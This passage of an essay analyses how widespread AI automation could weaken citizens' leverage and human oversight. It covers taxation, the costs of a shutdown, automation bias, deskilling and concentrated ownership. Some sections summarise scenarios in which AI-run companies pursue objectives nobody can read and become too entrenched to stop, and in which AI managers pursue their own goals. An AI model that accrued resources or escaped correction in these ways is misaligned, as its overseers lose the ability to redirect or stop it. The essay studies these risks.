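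Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine reproduce, attribute such differences to the threats that rulers faced. A ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to share the money, as in Acemoglu's model.

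The pair shows that a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide for them well. But Omanis could not vote the sultan out, so their better health is not evidence that they controlled their government. Von Knebel suggests that generous autocracies like this might be the most stable, because they would also have popular support.

### What happens when a government asks for taxes

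The comparison with oil states depends on the claim that taxation makes people demand a say in government. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tested this claim with an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government ran a property tax campaign in a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax. In the neighbourhoods with the campaign, 11.6% of owners paid the tax, compared with 0.1% in the others.

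People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, an increase of roughly 31%. Because Weigel assigned the campaign at random, this result is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between oil states.

The experiment supports only half of the argument, however, because it measured what citizens asked for, not whether the government conceded anything. Introducing a tax where hardly anyone paid before may also have a larger effect than removing one from people who have voted all their lives. Pensioners in rich countries pay less tax than they did at work, and many still vote. The example country's residents might attend fewer meetings about public spending once other people paid for it, but they would still care about the size of the payment they receive.

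### From employers to the state

If wages disappear, the state could replace them by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people more dependent on a government that, like their former employers, no longer needs them. The state would gain economic leverage over its citizens, who would have lost their own leverage over it.

Suppose a bookkeeper used to work for a firm and pay tax on her wages. If she quarrelled with her employer, she could look for another job, and if she criticised the government, her wages continued. In the example country, she now pays almost no tax and gets nearly all her income from the state. She can't move to another country as easily as she could change jobs, so a government that wanted to silence her could threaten to cut off her income.

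How serious this is depends on how the government can use its new power. If everybody receives the same amount, the government can't stop the bookkeeper's income without stopping everyone's, including that of its own supporters, so a cut would probably cost it votes. If a minister could withhold payments from individuals, he could punish critics one at a time and the rest would have little reason to object. The shift from employers to the state is therefore most dangerous when officials have discretion over individual payments. (Whether a secure payment gives people enough moral standing is a separate matter.)

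Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger point that, before automation, a failure in one institution did not have to spread to the others. Workers under a bad government still had wages, and people without work could still turn to the government. In the example country, however, one vote in parliament decides both how people are governed and what income they receive. A remedy that restores people's income can leave them dependent on a single institution, with no other to turn to if it fails.

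### Taxing the machines

A government that pays everyone an income must find the money, and it can no longer get it by taxing work. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) give a formula for the largest share of national income that a government can raise from labour taxes:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much the taxable base shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a country with a labour share of 60% can raise at most 46% of national income this way. For the example country, with a labour share of 3%, the limit is just under 3%.

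In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) summarise Korinek and Lockwood's work and propose a tax that fits it. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labour earns much less but people still account for most consumption, so governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption, which, unlike taxing capital, doesn't discourage saving or investment. In the second, AI systems also consume resources, and the government must decide how much of the AI capital itself to take.

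A token tax belongs to the first stage. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and produce, and many companies charge by the token. A company would owe the government a percentage of its token sales. The tax would apply only to sales to final users, so it would not cover a chatbot that one business sells to another. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, which would help countries that have no large AI companies.

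Companies could evade a token tax by under-reporting their tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies whose computers run the models should check the numbers from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. The first two methods are not yet reliable, which leaves only the most intrusive one. A company that ran a model on its own computers could also avoid the cloud companies' checks. Powerful countries could retaliate against the tax, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services.

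Irwin and colleagues present the token tax partly as a response to gradual disempowerment, and they urge governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could help fund a public payment, but it would not give people back the leverage they had as taxpayers. Suppose a resident of the example country receives $1,000 a month from the government, and out of that money spends $500 on AI services and $50 on token tax. The government would lose $50 a month if she stopped using AI in protest, but it would save $1,000 a month if it stopped her payment.

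### Whether votes can outlast the reasons for them

Elections might still work despite this. In *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish de facto power, which a group has because of what it can do by force, from de jure power, which political institutions give it. When they wrote, Britain's Labour Party governed because it had won an election, not because it had an army. The people of the example country have lost most of their de facto power but kept their de jure power.

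The revolt model requires institutions that can outlast the threat that produced them. The rich could not have calmed a crowd by offering it the vote if the vote lost its force as soon as the crowd went home. Acemoglu therefore treats de jure power as more lasting than de facto power. His basic model even assumes that democracy is irreversible once established, but this is a simplification, since the 2000 version allows for coups.

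Some evidence also suggests that rights can survive the loss of one reason for granting them. Britain and the United States ended conscription decades ago, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. But both governments still needed those men's work and taxes, so the example is weak evidence about a state that doesn't need its citizens as soldiers, workers or taxpayers. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, suggests that economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond could soften AI's harmful effects. This is most plausible if governments respond early, while voters still have some leverage.

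Whether democracy survives once citizens no longer pay for the state depends largely on why people support it. In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a campaigner for working-class votes in Britain, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", because he expected the vote to help workers get enough to eat. Acemoglu and Robinson think that such material interests usually matter most. If so, the owners of the AI firms would defend elections only while elections served them, and well-paid citizens might not defend them very hard. The political scientist Larry Diamond, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, holds that democracy becomes truly stable only when people value it for its own sake. If he is right, officials and citizens may defend elections long after citizens have stopped paying for the state.

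Good intentions may also be less reliable once a government needs few people's cooperation. Suppose the government in the example country loses an election and refuses to leave. Today it would need thousands of police officers, clerks and judges to go along with it, and enough refusals would defeat it. If the interior minister alone operates the police systems, he doesn't have to persuade any of them. The country could instead require approval from a court or an electoral commission before those systems act against protesters or officials. This would prevent a minister who had lost an election from using them that way on his own, without making the systems any less obedient.

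Such protections are most useful before a democracy starts to decline. Von Knebel cites research finding that only about a fifth of democracies that began to turn authoritarian avoided a breakdown. The example country's residents could still vote for a party that promised to divide control of the police, but after a cancelled election they would be unable to vote and would have little to withhold from the government.

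## When dependence becomes too costly to reverse

Dependence on AI is irreversible in practice when people could lawfully and physically end it but would not accept the consequences. This can happen even where a parliament answers to its voters, has the legal right to switch off any AI system and employs engineers who know how to do it. The example country is in roughly this position, because it could not keep food and power going for more than a few days after a full shutdown.

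Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give dependence as one reason why an off switch might not be enough. The usual case for one, they point out, assumes that people can recognise a danger in time, trace it to machines within their reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption, because an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene if it has no workable alternative. They would therefore ask whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, since a nominal right to do so may be worth little. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often organisations get into this position.

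### How a country gets there

In the example country, the company that runs the power grid at first uses software to advise its controllers on when to start each power station. The software's advice is usually better than the controllers' own judgement, so the company lets it decide.

The company then has less reason to pay for people and equipment it rarely uses. It stops replacing controllers who retire, closes the training centre and sells the manual control room. The country loses the ability to run the grid by hand even if no controller forgets how.

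Meanwhile, the grid's software begins adjusting the supply many times a second, and AI-run factories start and stop their machines to match. No human team could keep up, so the company buys more AI to monitor the software. By this stage, replacing the software with human controllers would take more than retraining them. The factories would also have to slow down to a pace that people could manage, which might mean rebuilding them.

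The energy regulator can still order the company to switch the software off. But everyone knows that switching it off would black out the country, so the company no longer takes the threat seriously.

None of these steps guarantees the next. Airlines have used autopilots for decades, but regulators still make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, so pilots keep their skills. The grid company's dependence became hard to reverse when it stopped paying for training and spare equipment, and a regulator could have required it to keep paying for both.

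### What a shutdown would cost

A simple calculation shows how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose AI systems run a share *s* of a country's operations. When they go off, output falls by that share and stays there until people have learned to do the work, which takes *T* years. The cost, measured in years of normal output, is

cost = s × T

| AI's share of operations | 30 days to replace it | Five years to replace it |
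|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% of a year's output | Half a year's output |
| 90% | 7.4% of a year's output | 4.5 years' output |

If AI runs 10% of operations and people can take over in 30 days, a shutdown costs about as much as a mild recession. If AI runs 90% and people need five years, a shutdown costs nearly 550 times as much. Most of the increase comes from the longer replacement time, which multiplies the cost by about 61, while AI's larger share multiplies it by nine. A shutdown would therefore cost a country that relies heavily on AI much less if people could take over quickly.

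Whether a shutdown is worthwhile also depends on the harm it would prevent. If the harm is uncertain, its expected size is its full size multiplied by its probability. The next table shows how likely a harm must be to justify shutting the systems down, assuming a shutdown would certainly prevent it.

| Harm that a shutdown would prevent | 10% share, 30 days | 90% share, five years |
|---|---|---|
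| 2% of a year's output | Above 41% | Never worthwhile |
| One year's output | Above 0.8% | Never worthwhile |
| Ten years' output | Above 0.08% | Above 45% |

The less dependent country can act on an early warning. If its engineers think there is a 1% chance of a fault that would destroy a year's output, it should switch its AI systems off while they investigate. The more dependent country should leave its systems running even if that fault is certain. It should shut them down only if there is a nearly 50% chance of a catastrophe, and few warnings about new technology are that definite.

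The formula is crude. If people took over the work at a steady rate over the five years, the loss would be 2.25 years' output instead of 4.5. A government could also switch off only the dangerous systems, or switch everything off for a week and then restart. With AI running 90% of operations, a week's shutdown would reduce a year's output by 1.7%, which is bearable if engineers can fix the problem in that time. But total output leaves out the worst of the damage, because nobody can live for five years on a tenth of normal output if the missing part includes most of the food.

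### Why nobody believes the threat

The same numbers determine whether a government can use a shutdown as a threat. Suppose AI-run factories are polluting rivers and will cause damage equal to one year's output over the next two decades. Parliament threatens to switch off the factories' systems, and everything connected to them, unless the owners clean up.

In the less dependent country, parliament would lose 0.8% of a year's output by carrying out its threat to shut down the systems, and would save a whole year's. The owners know this, so they clean up and the systems stay on. In the more dependent country, parliament would lose 4.5 years' output to save one, so the owners expect no shutdown and keep polluting. Parliament has the same legal power in both countries, but in the more dependent one it never orders a shutdown, so there is no order for anyone to disobey.

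Owners might still fear that an angry parliament would accept a loss that makes no economic sense, since countries have fought ruinous wars to stay independent. The owners would also lose most of their income in a shutdown.

More importantly, a shutdown is rarely the only threat. Parliament could fine the polluters, prosecute their directors or appoint new operators, all for far less than 4.5 years' output. New operators could order the systems to stop polluting, and in the example country the systems would obey. If a shutdown costs too much, people lose a last resort, but they can still correct their economy unless the lesser measures fail too. Those measures depend on officials who can tell what the systems are doing.

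### Do people keep checking?

Officials may stop checking a system's advice carefully once it is usually right. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues illustrate this bias with an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more effort.

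The original study gives a more mixed picture. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

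Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, though Beck and colleagues call this only a "weak tendency". They also rejected fewer correct figures, so they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with people who liked it missing more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference.

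Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. An official who supervises a hospital budget mostly has to catch the second kind. But every participant saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors without them.

Experts doing familiar work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did tasks close to their real jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct AI advice more often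 than they accepted wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) is more directly relevant to faster operations because it put medical experts under time pressure. The experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and made 560 assessments with AI support. In 38 of these, about 7%, they dropped a correct judgement because of wrong advice, while in 29 the advice corrected their mistake. Time pressure did not make them drop correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

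People evidently don't accept a machine's advice automatically, at least when they look at one case at a time and form their own view first. None of these experiments tested the situation of the official in the example country, who may have to supervise thousands of adjustments a day and has no time to form a view of each. The military study also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they overlooked problems the system didn't flag. Someone who approves decisions without reading them is more likely to make the second mistake.

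### Do people lose their skills?

People who can no longer do a job will need longer to take over from a machine, which raises *T*. Bengio and colleagues report that after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it, but they don't say whether the fall is relative or in percentage points.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6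 to 10.5), or about 21% in relative terms, so anyone who reads "6%" as a relative fall would considerably underestimate the loss.

It is less certain that AI caused the fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six, in fewer examinations). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study does not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation and finds no other direct evidence of lost skill.

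A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and in 30.0% after they stopped. Among the experienced doctors the rate fell slightly, from 28.3% to 27.2%, which could easily be due to chance. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study, so the two results are not directly comparable, but together they leave open whether using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy.

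Even if the Polish result is right, it is very weak evidence about whole societies. The doctors became less thorough, but they could still have examined patients the day after losing the AI. A country loses a skill when it stops training people, which can happen while its existing experts are as good as ever. So the fall in junior hiring in occupations exposed to AI may matter more than any change in experienced doctors, though the cause of that fall is disputed. Bengio and colleagues call society-wide effects "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect them.

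### Electricity and farming

Rich countries depend on the power grid and still control it. Farming is an even clearer case, since hunting and gathering could feed only a small fraction of the people now alive. By the formula above, abandoning either would cost far more than 4.5 years' output. Yet hardly anyone thinks that humanity has lost control of society by depending on farming. If the comparison with AI is fair, a high cost of reversal does not by itself amount to a loss of control.

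One reply is that AI makes decisions, whereas electricity is only an input. Electricity works the same way whether it powers a police station or a newspaper that criticises the police. An AI system that allocates hospital budgets decides which hospitals get the money, so a country that depends on the system also depends on its decisions.

The reply is partly right, but the contrast is less sharp than it seems. People who depend on electricity and food also depend on decisions by grid controllers, farmers and supermarket buyers. But a government can replace a power company's managers without cutting off the electricity, just as it can set speed limits without banning cars. The important distinction is therefore between how hard a system is to stop and how hard it is to redirect.

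| What people depend on | Cost of stopping it | Cost of redirecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enormous | Usually modest |
| Farming | Enormous | Usually modest |
| Obedient AI that people still supervise | Enormous | Usually modest |
| Obedient AI that nobody supervises | Enormous | Unknown, possibly very high |

Suppose the example country's parliament wants to give rural hospitals more money. If officials understand how the budget system works, they can change its instructions and check the results a month later, and the country is no worse off than one that depends on electricity. If officials stopped keeping track of how the system worked years ago, it will still carry out a new instruction, but they may not know whether the change will also close the only maternity ward in a distant town, or how to tell whether the system has done what they wanted.

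AI failures can also be harder to notice than electricity failures. Everyone notices a power cut within seconds, but a budget system could gradually neglect one group of patients without anyone noticing, and the patients might think they were just unlucky. The comparison with electricity therefore fails where people depend on decisions they can no longer judge. This is passive loss of control, and it is worse when a shutdown would do so much damage that people can't escape by switching the system off.

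### Would fallback capacity be enough?

The example country could make a shutdown cheaper by keeping food reserves, manual controls and trained crews. Suppose these let people take over in 60 days instead of five years. With AI running 90% of operations, a shutdown would then cost about 15% of a year's output instead of 4.5 years' output. If these preparations cost 1% of output every year, the country would spend half a year's output on them over 50 years. They would be worthwhile if the chance of needing one full shutdown in that time is above about 11%. They could be worthwhile at lower odds too, because owners who believe parliament would order a shutdown may give it what it wants without one.

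This assumes that people could eventually do everything the machines did. In a country where human work earns only 3% of national income, no amount of training would let people match the machines' output. A realistic fallback would provide food, heat and hospital care, but at a much lower standard of living. Voters might well accept that for a few months if the alternative were bad enough, but they would never accept famine.

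The backup also has to work when the main system fails. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that fallbacks must be independent enough of the failure they are meant to cover. A second data centre running the same model would keep services going after a fire at the first, but it would repeat any error in the model. A manual control room would be of little use if its telephones depended on the network that had failed.

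Crews need practice as well. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether an organisation's staff lean too heavily on AI. They also note that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so they will resist doing it by hand. The example country might run one region's water and hospitals manually for a week each year. Residents would have to put up with slower service, and politicians would be tempted to cancel the exercise after a few years if nothing had gone wrong.

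If the example country had a tested fallback, its dependence on AI would no longer be practically irreversible. Parliament could credibly threaten a shutdown, and the country would survive one. But its people might still not be in control. If nobody monitored the AI systems, nobody would know when to call out the crews. And if the owners of the AI firms employed the crews, parliament would need the owners' help to use the fallback against them.

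## Who holds power after automation

If the people of the example country no longer control it, someone else may. If one family directs the whole economy, most humans have lost control to a few others, which is different from humans losing control altogether. One way to find out who holds power is to ask whose change of mind would change what the economy does. The answer could be the owners of the firms, the AI systems that run the firms, or nobody.

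### Owners

A machine's owner can normally decide what it does and stop others from using it. If machines do almost all the work, it seems their owners can decide almost everything the economy does.

Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), which he later reworked for *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that AI would also make ownership more powerful. Rich people now find it hard to turn money into results because they need talented people, who are rare, hard to identify and often more attached to their own projects than to pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX started, and it employs almost as many people (11,000 against 13,000), yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. With AI, an investor who can pay for the computing could run as many copies of the best system as she likes, on whatever work she chooses. People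 without money would lose their main way of overtaking people who have it. Laine suggests that investors might launch hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, with no need for founders.

Ownership may also become more concentrated. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), argue that a shortage of workers used to limit the returns from accumulating wealth. When rich people bought more machines, there were too few workers to use them all, so each machine earned less and wages rose. This stops happening once machines need no workers. The rich also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because many fast-growing firms are private and closed to small investors.

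Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If nearly all income came from capital, they think the income coefficient might reach about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

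If the owners are in charge, humans still control the example country's economy, but power has become concentrated in very few of them.

However, owners have only the rights that the law gives them and the state enforces. A family that owned every farm in the country still could not lawfully use a pesticide that parliament had banned. Laine himself expects owners to gain power, but "not necessarily over people" as long as liberal institutions stay strong.

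In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that governments might require AI systems to obey the government rather than the companies that built them. He adds that voters who accept large fortunes for the sake of economic growth might be less generous to plutocrats who no longer contribute anything. He thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax wealth heavily enough to shrink the fortunes over time, although he admits that campaigners for a wealth tax are currently losing. Owning the firms therefore gives control of the country only if the owners can stop the government from using its powers over them.

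### Competition

Owners may also have less choice than they appear to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines a scenario he calls the production web. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that hold back from automating fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They also sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Even their board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

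Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but competition leads to the same result. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he soon catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, changing one company or aligning one AI system may achieve little.

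Suppose the owner of the example country's largest food firm keeps human inspectors in every factory, which raises her prices by 5%. Like the hammer-maker whose rival bought robots, she has to back down or close, so her decision has no lasting effect. The other owners might all want inspectors too but be afraid to go first. Parliament could require every firm to hire inspectors, but foreign firms would still undercut them unless the rule also covered imports. In one of Critch's versions, some countries attract automated companies by relaxing their rules, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind.

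Competition may prevent owners from choosing a more expensive way to make bread, but it leaves them much freer to choose how to use their profits. Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2% of her fortune each year on things that bring no return, such as parks. After 50 years, her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 29%, but her fortune is 47 times as large as it was at the start. She has lost influence only where relative wealth matters, for example if both owners want the same land.

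This makes the end of Critch's story less likely in the example country, because owners also need air and water and could order their machines to protect both. Critch's companies, however, are not obedient in the sense assumed here, because they pursue objectives that emerged from training and that nobody can read.

Even if machines obey their owners, the owners could still lose their ability to choose, which is called passive loss of control. To keep up with rivals, a company's board might tell its AI manager to consult the board only in emergencies. Ten years later, the board might know too little about the company to give the manager better orders.

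### Owners who do not manage

Shareholders had this problem long before AI. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932) described how ownership had separated from control in large American companies. These companies often had so many small shareholders that none of them could direct the managers. Shareholders still received dividends, but the managers made the decisions and might put their own interests first.

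AI managers could bring ownership and control of companies back together. An obedient AI system would not put its own status or promotion ahead of the owner's instructions, as human executives can. A family that owned a company outright could therefore instruct the system directly and have more control than any owner who relies on human executives.

If a company has a million small shareholders, its AI manager obeys its operator, who is probably the chairman of the board. He has more power than a chairman who has to persuade human staff, because there are no employees to refuse his orders or tell a newspaper about them. AI managers would increase the chairman's control over the company without giving the shareholders any more control over him.

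Even an owner who operates her own systems has to rely on their advice. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Laine's essay argued that if owners pursued abstract goals through vastly more intelligent advisers, the advisers would really be in control. Whether they would be depends on whether the owner can judge the results. She can see whether a bridge stands, but if she asks her advisers to spend her fortune on enriching the country's culture, she may have to rely on them even to tell her whether they have succeeded.

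### Companies run by AI

AI systems might also gain power through the law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to help assign responsibility when AI systems cause harm. These systems can copy themselves, work in swarms and vanish, so it may be impossible to tell which one caused a harm or who should pay for it.

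An A-corp would be a company run by AI systems. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to be identifiable humans, who would normally risk only what they had invested. They would give a secure digital key to an AI manager, which could then give other systems narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anything a system did with valid credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI systems to act in public only through registered A-corps.

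Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to pursue their own goals, and propose fines that would deter misconduct by taking away the money and computing power the managers need for those goals. They discuss the objection that successful A-corps will accumulate wealth, which may leave AI systems in control of much of the economy.

Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. The state could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, perhaps as a basic income. Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to address other kinds of disempowerment. People could still vote to ban AI from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they had proved trustworthy, or require developers to train AI systems in different ways so that the systems did not all share the same goals.

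The argument about taxes is fairly convincing, since a government can tax registered companies with named owners more easily than anonymous software. The political argument depends on votes still counting when the government no longer needs the voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. If votes stop counting, A-corps would make AI-held wealth easier to see without giving people a reliable way to limit it.

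The owners would also keep considerable power. Arbel and colleagues point out that an owner who disliked how an A-corp used its money could take all its assets as dividends and close it. She might instead let a profitable AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. Some resources would then leave human control with her consent.

When AI systems are obedient, saying that they hold power usually means that nobody does. In the example country, AI systems have no goals that conflict with their operators' instructions, so an A-corp would be a company without human managers. An owner who paid attention could redirect or close it. If she stopped paying attention, it would keep following her old instructions, and no AI system would have chosen its direction.

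### How investors limit governments

Parliament can overrule any owner in the example country by passing a law. *The Market as Prison* (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, explains why elected governments often hesitate to do this even when no company lobbies or threatens them. If a new law lowers firms' expected profits, they invest less. The economy slows, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government. Politicians know this and drop many reforms before proposing them. Firms don't need to plan this, because each is only looking after its own profits.

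In the example country, few people have jobs to lose, but the population lives on a payment funded by a tax on the firms' profits. Suppose parliament raises the tax from 50% to 60%, and firms respond by moving a quarter of their operations abroad. The tax then brings in 60% of the remaining three-quarters, or 45% of the original profits, down from 50%. The payment has to fall by a tenth, although parliament meant to increase it.

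Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital flight easier. Factories that need no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, and investors can relocate quickly by building their new factories elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and puts all her new investment in the lower-tax country, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the other in about a decade. If she earns 100%, this will take a year. Governments could agree on a common tax, but a country that refused might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others combined.

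Governments could still tax land, which cannot leave the country. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for no more than about 5% of world income, so taxes on land and other resources could not replace most of the lost revenue for a long time.

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to test the claim that governments must always give way to investors. They found that a government can redistribute a great deal by taxing the profits owners consume and giving relief for the profits they invest. In the model, such a tax does not reduce investment once it is in force.

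Suppose an owner can earn 10% at home or 7% abroad. A 50% tax on profits made at home would leave her with 5% there, so she would invest abroad. If the government instead takes half of whatever she withdraws to spend, wherever she has invested it, then withdrawing $100 today buys her $50 of goods. If she invests the $100 at home and withdraws $110 next year, she can buy $55 of goods, which is still 10% more. This second tax makes her poorer but gives her no reason to invest less or move her money.

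Przeworski and Wallerstein found, however, that a tax can reduce investment before it takes effect. If she learns today that the tax will start next year, she can spend $100 untaxed now or have $55 to spend later, so she will probably spend instead of investing. A government that expects to face an election during the resulting slump may never introduce the tax. She might also emigrate, though Trammell and Patel think people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is.

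A tax on consumption can fund a generous public payment, but it doesn't change who runs the firms. An owner who reinvests everything pays none of this tax and controls more each year. Trammell and Patel conclude that only redistributing capital itself would keep ownership widespread.

### Changing who owns the firms

So far a small minority has owned nearly all the shares in the example country. The table shows what changes under three other arrangements.

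| Owners | Who can redirect the firms | Competition | How owners can put pressure on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family | The family | Only from abroad | By deliberately refusing to invest |
| A few rival firms | Each firm's main shareholders | At home and abroad | By investing wherever profits are highest, without any plan |
| All citizens equally | Whoever casts or collects the shareholders' votes | At home and abroad | Very little, because the owners are also the voters |

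One family could easily put inspectors in every food factory, because it would have no domestic rivals to undercut it. The family would be firmly in control, but everyone else would depend on its goodwill. A few rival firms would each have less power over parliament, but would find it harder to change course. An owner's freedom to choose a direction can therefore conflict with the public's safety from that owner.

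Equal shares would restore people's income. Every citizen would receive dividends from the firms, so an ordinary budget vote could no longer take away anyone's entire income. The dividends would also continue if the firms moved abroad, whereas revenue from a tax on local profits might not. But the shares might not stay equal. If one citizen spent all her dividends and another reinvested half of his at a return of 10%, he would own more than 11 times as much as she did after 50 years. To prevent this, parliament would have to restrict sales or keep redistributing shares.

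Control is harder to restore. If 20 million adults owned every firm equally, each would have one vote in 20 million, and the separation of ownership from control that Berle and Means described would be at its most extreme. Hardly anyone would have a reason to study the accounts, and the chairman who operated the AI systems could do largely what he wanted.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control over capital they give people. A basic income gives little, because people can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, through which the state owns shares on the public's behalf, gives somewhat more. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves and can vote with them unless they are non-voting. Trammell and Ho add that a democratically run fund that used its votes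 aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of separate shareholdings.

According to The New Republic, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving 50% of the largest AI companies' stock into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. If the shares carried votes, the fund could also influence what the companies did. But the government would then be the companies' main shareholder as well as their regulator, and citizens would again depend on a single institution.

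Trammell and Ho also describe a more extreme version of universal basic capital, in which each citizen owns particular machines and has a switch that can turn them off. The switch would replace the leverage people lost when strikes stopped working. In the earlier model with 10,000 machines, a strike by every worker reduces output by 3%. If the owners of a tenth of the machines switched them off, output would fall by nearly 10%. Switching off a machine that runs a hospital would be dangerous, and Trammell and Ho admit the idea might sound cartoonish.

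Equal shares would give the public somewhat more control even if nobody used the votes attached to them. In the original example country, the owners have the wealth to influence parliament and a strong motive to stop it from taxing them. Equal ownership would leave no separate group of wealthy owners to compete with voters for influence, so parliament could regulate the firms more freely. Foreign competition would still limit regulation, and citizens who wanted higher dividends might oppose costly rules.

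Concentrated ownership is therefore a large part of the problem in the example country, but not all of it. Owning equal shares would not help anyone understand how the health budget system works, and an interior minister who alone operated the police systems could still refuse to leave office.

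## Whether people who are well provided for have still lost control

The residents of the example country live better than most people do today, and nobody mistreats them. They could still have lost something important, according to republican political philosophy, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American Republican Party. It holds that a person who lives at someone else's discretion is unfree, even if the other person is kind.

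### The kind master

A Roman slave depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, stresses that he remained a slave however much latitude the master gave him. Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997) had already built a modern theory of freedom on this idea. For people who depend on a provider, the argument has five steps:

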